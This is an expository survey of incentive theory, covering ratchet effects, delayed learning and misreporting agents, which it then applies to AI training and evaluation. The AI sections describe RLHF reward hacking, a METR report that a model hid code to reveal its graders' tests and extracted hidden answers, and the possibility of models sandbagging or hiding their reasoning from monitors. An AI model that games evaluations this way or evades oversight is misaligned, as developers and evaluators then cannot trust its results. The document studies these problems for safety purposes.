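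At *δ* = 0.9, the planner would need a first-year bonus of at least 1.34 to be sure that an able firm reveals itself. Its best choice is about 1.25, even though an able firm then hides about 40 per cent of the time. Freixas and colleagues prove that when the firm loses more by hiding at a higher bonus, as it does here, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a single year. A planner who expects firms to hold back may need to pay more for output, even though gaming was usually a reason to put less weight on a measure.

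The planner may also set a first-year scheme so demanding that a weak firm produces nothing. An able firm would then have to shut down for a year to pass as weak, which costs it more than cutting output. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the planner's best policy even if the planner would want both kinds of firm to operate when the scheme lasts only one year.

Bhaskar studies a different case, in which both sides are still learning how hard the job is. If the worker slacks, the employer thinks the job is harder than it is and later pays too much. A stronger incentive prevents this but may make the worker do too much, because the worker can quit if the employer then thinks the job is easier than it is. So the employer cannot implement any effort level between the minimum and the maximum in the current period. Bhaskar considers sharing the gains with workers as one way to solve this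 problem.

### Evidence for the ratchet effect

A worker who holds back looks much like one who can't do more, so the ratchet effect is hard to measure. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, tested for it in North Carolina. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if pupils' scores beat a target that depended on their earlier scores. High scores in grade five therefore raised the grade-six target for the same pupils.

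Schools that end at grade five don't have to meet that target, because their pupils have moved to another school. Schools that run to grade eight do, so the theory predicts they will push less hard in grade five. Macartney compared the two kinds of school before and after the reform, and compared grade five with grade four to allow for other trends. Grade-five scores were 4.7 to 5.9 per cent of a standard deviation higher in schools that ended at grade five than in those that ran to grade eight. The gap was 3.9 to 5.6 per cent of a standard deviation when the comparison was with schools that ended at grade six.

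School principals could also have produced the gap by moving their best teachers between grades, but Macartney attributes more than half of it to effort. The comparison can't show how much of that effort went into drilling students for the test. Teachers in a school that ends at grade five have a particular reason to drill, because the students' next school has to beat the inflated scores.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. A principal that has to compete for agents can't easily take away everything they gain by revealing their ability.

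*The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirms that targets rise after good performance but rejects a ratchet effect among managers. The rejection is clearer where long-term commitments are credible. It also argues that earlier tests could find an effect where none exists. A higher target discourages effort only if it is harder to reach. If a manager has a good year because a new product is easy to sell, her next target can rise without becoming harder to reach.

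### Effort that lasts

In Weitzman's model, the extra output disappears after a year while the target stays higher. The effects of teaching can last longer. In Macartney's model, pupils carry a share *γ* of any gain into the next year, and the school's next target rises by a share *α* of it. The school therefore loses *α* − *γ* next year for each point it gains now, or nothing if the two shares are equal.

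A rule that would fail in a single round can also work over several rounds if effort has lasting effects. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to a student's score this year and every later year, while an hour of drill adds 5 points this year only. If she takes one test, she drills, whatever the test's weight. If she takes three annual tests with equal weight and doesn't discount later scores, an hour of study is worth 9 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 3 in the third, so she studies for the first two years and drills in the last.

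If the university instead rewards each year's improvement over the year before, an hour of study in the first year is worth only 3 points. But drilling in either of the first two years is worth nothing, because the 5 points she gains one year count against her the next. Rewarding improvement weakens the incentive to study, but it also removes the incentive to drill in every year but the last.

In *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021), Harris, Heidari and Wu study how an agent's effort accumulates across rounds. The principal chooses a sequence of assessment rules, and the agent's past effort becomes part of a state that affects later scores. They find that the principal can direct effort towards what it wants more effectively over several rounds than in one.

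### Using feedback late

The principal can also delay using what agents reveal. If an agent discounts the future and her behaviour today can't affect the rule for a long time, she has little to gain by misleading the principal. In 2022, Haghtalab and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for learning in Stackelberg games with agents who look ahead.

Suppose the agent has at most 1 at stake in each round, and the principal waits *D* rounds before using her data. Her total possible gain from a different rule is then worth at most *δᴰ*/(1 − *δ*) to her today. At *δ* = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings this bound below 0.1, and each further 22 rounds cuts it by a factor of ten. She may still mislead the principal when she gives up almost nothing now by doing so, so the learning method has to tolerate small departures from her best response.

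Delaying the targets' response to output also weakens the ratchet. With *δ* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.5, a further ten-year delay would raise the factory's effective incentive from 18 to 71 per cent of *b*, but its targets would then depend on output from more than a decade earlier.

The delay slows learning whenever each test depends on the result of the last. Seven yes-or-no tests can find a threshold to within 1 per cent of its range, but with a delay of 44 rounds after each one, they take about 300 rounds instead of seven. More patient agents require a longer delay for the same guarantee. At *δ* = 0.99, it rises from 44 rounds to nearly 700. If a platform updates its rule every day and a seller discounts by 10 per cent a year, the delay is about 99 years. This is a worst-case calculation, since few sellers could gain that much by misleading a platform, but it shows why delay suits slow decisions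 and impatient agents better.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use delay in a setting where the principal knows much less. In each round, the agent draws a private type, reports a type that may be false, and takes a hidden action. The principal sees only the report and its own realised reward. It doesn't know either side's reward function, how the types are distributed or how much the agent discounts future rewards.

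Their method has three parts:

1. The principal delays its use of feedback so that the agent acts almost as if only the current round mattered.
2. It estimates what each type wants from the reports. Doubling all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change her choices, so the principal only needs the direction of her preferences. It finds this with a kind of binary search, which repeatedly narrows the range of possible angles.
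3. It chooses its next rule by being optimistic about its own reward and pessimistic about the agent's incentives. The rule thus allows for errors in the principal's estimates of what the agent wants.

The principal's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues attribute this slow growth partly to the reports. Earlier work found that the total can grow much faster in general contract problems without reports. If it grew with the 0.9 power of the number of rounds, for example, halving the average shortfall per round would take about 1,000 times as many rounds instead of four times.

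### Agents who learn by trial and error

An agent who looks ahead needs to know how the principal learns. Many agents don't know this and repeat what has worked. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study how much a principal can get from such agents without committing to a rule. They compare the principal's average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most it could get by announcing a rule and committing to it when the agent best-responds.

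The answer depends on how well the agent learns. A no-regret agent does about as well over time as if she had always taken the best single action. A no-swap-regret agent meets a higher standard, because she also couldn't have gained much by replacing one of her actions with another every time she used it.

If the agent has no private information, the principal can get close to the Stackelberg value against either kind of agent by using the same rule every round. The principal doesn't have to promise this, because the agent learns from what the principal does. Against a no-swap-regret agent, the principal can't get much more than the Stackelberg value, even if it knows the agent's learning method and keeps changing the rule.

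The principal's possible loss is larger than the possible gain. If the agent's average swap regret is 0.01, the principal can gain on the order of 0.01 above the Stackelberg value but can fall short of it by on the order of 0.1. For example, a tenth of the time the agent may take an action that is 0.1 worse for her, and each of these choices could reduce the principal's payoff by up to 1.

A principal can sometimes exploit an agent who only follows past averages. Suppose a successful task is worth 100 to a platform. Careful work always succeeds and costs a worker 42, ordinary work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs her 32, and doing nothing costs her nothing. The platform sees only whether the task succeeds. If its pay must stay fixed, it does best by paying 50 for each success, which is just enough to induce careful work and leaves the platform 50 a round.

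Suppose the platform instead pays 50 per success for 800 rounds and nothing for the next 200. A worker who chooses whatever would have paid best on average so far works carefully for the first 800 rounds. Over the last 200, average pay per success falls from 50 to 40. Ordinary work has the best record in that range, so she does it unpaid until the end. The platform averages 56 a round, and the worker ends up with nothing overall. A no-swap-regret worker would have noticed that she lost money in every round of ordinary work. Lin and Chen prove that this kind of exploitation is possible, using a case in which the principal controls information instead of pay. They also cite work showing that a principal can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret agent if the agent has private information.

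In a principal-agent bandit, the principal also has to learn what each option is worth and how much it must pay the agent to try it. Suppose a delivery firm wants a rider to use a new route, and he will agree for a payment somewhere between 0 and 16. The firm can offer 8, then raise or lower the offer depending on his answer. By halving the range each time, it can find the amount to within 1 in four offers. Wu and colleagues describe earlier methods that use a similar search, but those methods require the principal to observe the agent's choices.

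The search works less well if the rider is still exploring. If he gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the chance that all four answers are right is 66 per cent. Making each offer five times and going by the majority raises this to about 97 per cent but takes 20 rounds. Repetition doesn't help if his preferences change as he learns the route, or if he refuses offers deliberately to make the firm think he needs 16. Deliberate refusal is the ratchet effect again, and the firm would need a remedy such as delay.

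### Candidates who misreport

The options in a bandit problem can also be agents, like the creators of clickbait discussed earlier. In *MESHA*, Li and Zhong (2026) consider a hiring platform that must find the best applicant in a fixed number of interviews. Applicants may misreport their features, such as their experience, but their interview results depend on their true features.

Standard methods use the reported features to decide whom to interview. Li and Zhong show that weaker applicants can exploit this by coordinating their reports so that the best applicant's features look like a mixture of theirs. The method then never interviews her, because it treats the interview as adding no information. No test of the reported features alone can detect the coordination.

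The MESHA algorithm works in stages and gives every remaining applicant the same number of interviews in each stage. With 16 applicants and 640 interviews, for example, it would run four stages of up to 160 interviews each, starting with ten per applicant. After each stage, it compares each applicant's interview results with what their reported features predict, removes anyone for whom the two differ too much, and keeps the better performers.

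In equilibrium, every applicant tries to pass the check, even though they all know how the algorithm works. The chance of choosing a clearly worse applicant falls exponentially with the number of interviews. However, the check adds a large overhead, which grows with the square of the number of features. In Li and Zhong's simulations, MESHA consistently found the best applicant, while methods that used reported features to choose whom to interview failed. The guarantee would not cover applicants who could also game the interview.

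### What the principal has to promise

Most of these remedies work only if agents believe what the principal says about its future behaviour.

| Setting | What the principal must commit to | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that follow output | The formula for later targets | Able agents may hide what they can do |
| Delayed feedback | Not using recent data early | Agents expect early use and mislead it from the start |
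| Effort that lasts | The later rules | Agents have less reason to invest in study |
| Misreported features | Removing anyone who fails the check | Strong candidates can exaggerate more safely |
| Agents who learn by trial and error | Nothing, if it keeps its rule fixed in practice | The agent can still learn the rule from experience |

Keeping each promise can later hurt the principal. If the best applicant fails the check, removing her loses the best hire. A platform that waits to use recent data makes worse decisions in the meantime.

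Freixas and colleagues show that a planner who can commit never does worse than one who can't, because it can always promise to do what it would have done anyway. In the two-year example, it could promise to pay 0.9 above a quota of 0.45 in both years, which would give an able firm no reason to hide its ability. With the second year discounted at 0.9, the total benefit would be about 1.92, compared with 1.85 under the best linear scheme without commitment.

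They suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit. A planner can change the scheme whenever it likes, and its successor may not feel bound by it. A plan that covers many firms for many years is also expensive to design. The planner may later learn new information from other sources, so a full commitment would have to specify in advance how the planner would respond to whatever it learned.

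## AI systems as the agents

AI developers run a similar loop when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The developer is the principal, the language model is the agent, and the score is the proxy. If the developer repeats the process, people compare answers from the adjusted model, so each reward model influences the data used to fit the next one.

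Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system games a proxy, and overoptimisation when training optimises the proxy so far that the true reward falls.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation that may arise. In contracts between people, law and culture fill many of the gaps. A tutor who earns a bonus for her pupil's test score knows she mustn't steal the exam paper, even if her contract doesn't mention it. But a reward function based only on the score would also reward an AI tutor for raising the score by stealing the paper. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill such gaps as people do, but doesn't yet offer a method.

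### Where the analogy fails

Unlike an applicant, a language model in training needn't read the rule, weigh its costs or choose what to do. The developer samples answers, scores them and changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The result can look like a best response even if the model has no goals of its own. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely.

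A language model may also lack the costs that a human agent bears. Unlike a tutor, it has no wage to negotiate and gives up no free time to work. How much it games the proxy depends on how long the developer trains it and which answers it happens to produce during training. It is therefore more like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, which optimises the proxy indefinitely, than like the agents in the multitask model.

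Unlike a university, the developer can also train copies of the same system under two different rewards, compare them, and go back to an earlier version if both turn out badly. This lets it see how the system responds to a reward before committing to it. These abilities are less useful if the system behaves differently when it detects a test, or if it holds back to influence later training, as a patient agent might.

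### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against those smaller models. The large model's scores rose at first and later fell.

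They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model's answers by *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions (the KL divergence). One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. The true reward followed a different formula for each:

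- Best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets the early gains and *β* sets how strongly the curve bends down. Under best-of-*n*, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best of 6 answers has a true reward of about 0.75. The reward peaks at 1 with about 147 answers and falls back to 0.75 with 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

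Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the fall. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more, which is surprising if one expects larger models to be better at gaming the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and the answers they want.

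Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues note that this could depend heavily on the settings.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It describes a system's behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and the proxy and true rewards are directions in the same space. Training moves the behaviour in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side, which may lower the true reward.

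The same thing can happen to the tutor with a fixed lesson, where a unit of drill raises the score twice as much as a unit of study. If the lesson has room for one unit of effort and starts empty, steepest ascent on the score adds two units of drill for each unit of study. Learning rises until the lesson is full, when study takes up a third of it and the score is 1.67. After that, the tutor can raise the score only by replacing study with drill, which brings the score to 2 and learning to zero.

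Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to work out when to stop optimizing the proxy. The developer needs an upper limit, *θ*, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin *θ* times the length of the proxy's vector. For the tutor, *θ* is 63 degrees and the threshold is 2. Filling the lesson raises the score by 2.24 per unit of movement, so she continues until the lesson is full. She stops there because swapping study for drill would raise the score by only 0.71 per unit.

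In tests on small simulated environments such as grid mazes, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. That figure depends on the environments and rewards sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it must stop early enough to be safe for every true reward within the chosen angle of the proxy. If the developer sets that angle too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

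### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

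Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars in a traffic simulation to maximise average speed, a proxy for the true goal of short journeys. With human-like driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition excludes rewards that never resembled the goal. It also excludes a system that games heavily but still does slightly better than the base policy, so it is narrower than the earlier definition of gaming.

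Their main theorem limits how much harm optimisation can do. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, *P* the gain in the proxy, and *χ*² a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (*P* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²))/*r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1. If *χ*² is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35. If *χ*² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √*χ*² during training.

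The *χ*² penalty is much harsher on unusual behaviour than the KL divergence penalty developers normally use. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy, it counts for about 1,000 in *χ*² but only about 7 in KL divergence. The *χ*² penalty also compares the situations a system gets into, not only its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, each slightly smaller insulin dose looked harmless, but together they led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

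The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, *χ*² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
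| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Some penalty clearly helps. The advantage of the *χ*² penalty is large in the glucose task but small in RLHF, where the usual penalty already works well. The comparison also uses the penalty strength that gives each method the highest true reward, which a real developer can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the true reward in the RLHF case because it was itself a model, which they found could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

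### Repeated rounds of preference training

A developer can also collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that, if *α* and *β* stayed the same in every round, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds would add *βd* log *k* to the true reward. Going from four rounds to eight would therefore help only as much as going from one to two.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using smaller reward models and a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons of answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds as the smaller reward models got closer to the judge's preferences. Most methods brought smaller gains after the third round, and every method left some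 overoptimisation after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, possibly because the latest answers contain few examples of faults that training has already removed. A reward model trained only on those answers may stop penalising the old faults. Refitting on all past years also helped the university, but it did so by damping a cycle.

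Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far the optimisation could go. The alternatives, which built on the previous round's model, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A university can't start again in this way because it can't undo the tutoring its applicants have already had.

Four rounds with small models can't show whether the loop would reach a stable rule, let alone a good one.

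### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, preprint, March 2026) argues that every optimised AI system will neglect whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. In its adaptation of the multitask model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which the grader checks. The system's behaviour depends on the grade with weight *λ* and on the principal's true goal with weight 1 − *λ*.

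Their first proposition is sound within this model, but it shows only that some distortion is inevitable, not that it is serious. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the grader checks only one and gives it its true weight of 1, *λ* is a half, and each quality grows with the square root of effort. An even split would be best, but the system puts 80 per cent of its effort into the quality the grader checks. This lowers the true reward by only about 5 per cent.

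The proposition also depends on the model's assumption that the grader leaves some qualities out altogether. The paper's axioms require only that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the goal. A single score that adds up every quality with the right weights would meet that requirement and cause no distortion, like the perfect measure in Baker's model.

Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities a system will neglect. It predicts that a quality will get too little effort if the grader gives it less than its true weight. This is not always true. In the example with two qualities, if the grader gives the one it checks a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, that quality still gets 76 per cent of the effort, more than the ideal 50 per cent.

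Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns systems that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer that checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. Under these assumptions, Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows.

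They then claim that distortion therefore keeps getting worse, and cite their first proposition for this. But that proposition doesn't show how distortion changes with coverage. The table extends the same example to many equally important qualities.

| Share of qualities the grader checks | True reward lost if *λ* = 0.5 | True reward lost if only the grade matters |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1% | 5% |
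| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

If the system gives equal weight to the grade and the true goal, the share of reward lost eventually shrinks, because the grader checks only a few qualities and little effort can be diverted to them. The claim looks right only for a system driven almost entirely by the grade. The danger depends heavily on *λ*, which the developer would have to estimate from the system's behaviour.

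Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, a system will start to use some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate. Making the system more capable could then leave the principal worse off. Their argument for such a threshold is incomplete, and it assumes that more capable systems are harder to evaluate.

### Paying a second system to check the first

Agarwal and colleagues let the rewards change during training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answer. The solver gains from giving a wrong but persuasive answer unless the auditor catches it. The auditor is rewarded for catching errors but penalized for each check and for false alarms.

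Suppose a persuasive wrong answer is worth 0.5 to the solver, and the solver gets 2 less if the auditor catches it. The auditor gets 1 for a catch and loses 0.2 for each check and 0.6 for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 25 per cent of answers and the solver behaves well half the time. Doubling the solver's penalty halves the checking but leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, because the auditor would stop checking if the solver behaved well more often. Raising the reward for a catch to 3 would make the solver behave well 78 per cent of the time.

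Agarwal and colleagues study a solver model and a second model that can check its work. Suppose the solver would misbehave if it were never checked but not if it were always checked, and the checker gains more from catching misbehaviour than it loses by checking. They show that there is then no equilibrium in which each model sticks to one action. They also point out that models in training won't generally settle at the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses between its actions at random. They therefore use a controller that tries eight reward schemes, keeps each fixed while both models train, and increasingly chooses the schemes that have served the principal best.

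The test used a model with 7 billion parameters that could either write code or decline to answer. On held-out problems, wrong code fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent of all samples. The best fixed scheme ended at 59.8 per cent.

The result is promising but preliminary, since each method was trained only once. On a different set of 400 problems, the solver gave wrong answers 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under a simple fixed reward. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and by the principal's scoring it did worse than the untrained model. There is also no proof that the controller will find good rewards, because the value of each scheme changes as the models learn. The method also needs a reliable measure of the principal's value, which software tests provide for code but many other tasks lack.

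### When cheating changes the measurement

Reward hacking also affects how well outsiders can measure an AI system. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

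In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
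| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a system that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the same credit for finding the answers as for doing the work. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

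The evaluation doesn't show why the model cheats. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often it does, so some cheating may reflect unclear rules. But these examples are hard to excuse as misunderstandings, and the implied terms of a human worker's contract would forbid such acts.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the absence of such reasoning would become another proxy that the model could game.

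OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Developers as the agents

Developers play a second game when they compete for places on public leaderboards. The leaderboard's operator is now the principal and the developers are its agents, much as universities are in the *U.S. News* rankings. The theory of human agents fits this game better because companies have their own goals and costs and plan for later rounds.

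On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few developers could test many variants privately and disclose only the best result. The paper counted 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a random error of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high by luck.

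The operators replied that any developer may submit more variants and that they publish scores only for released models. Fresh votes after release would remove the luck, but not a real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters. A developer can gain that advantage by testing many variants, even if the chosen one is no better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for less than a third. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved performance on similar questions by up to 112 per cent. The operators objected that this figure came from a separate benchmark with an AI judge, so it doesn't show how far a developer could climb the Arena leaderboard.
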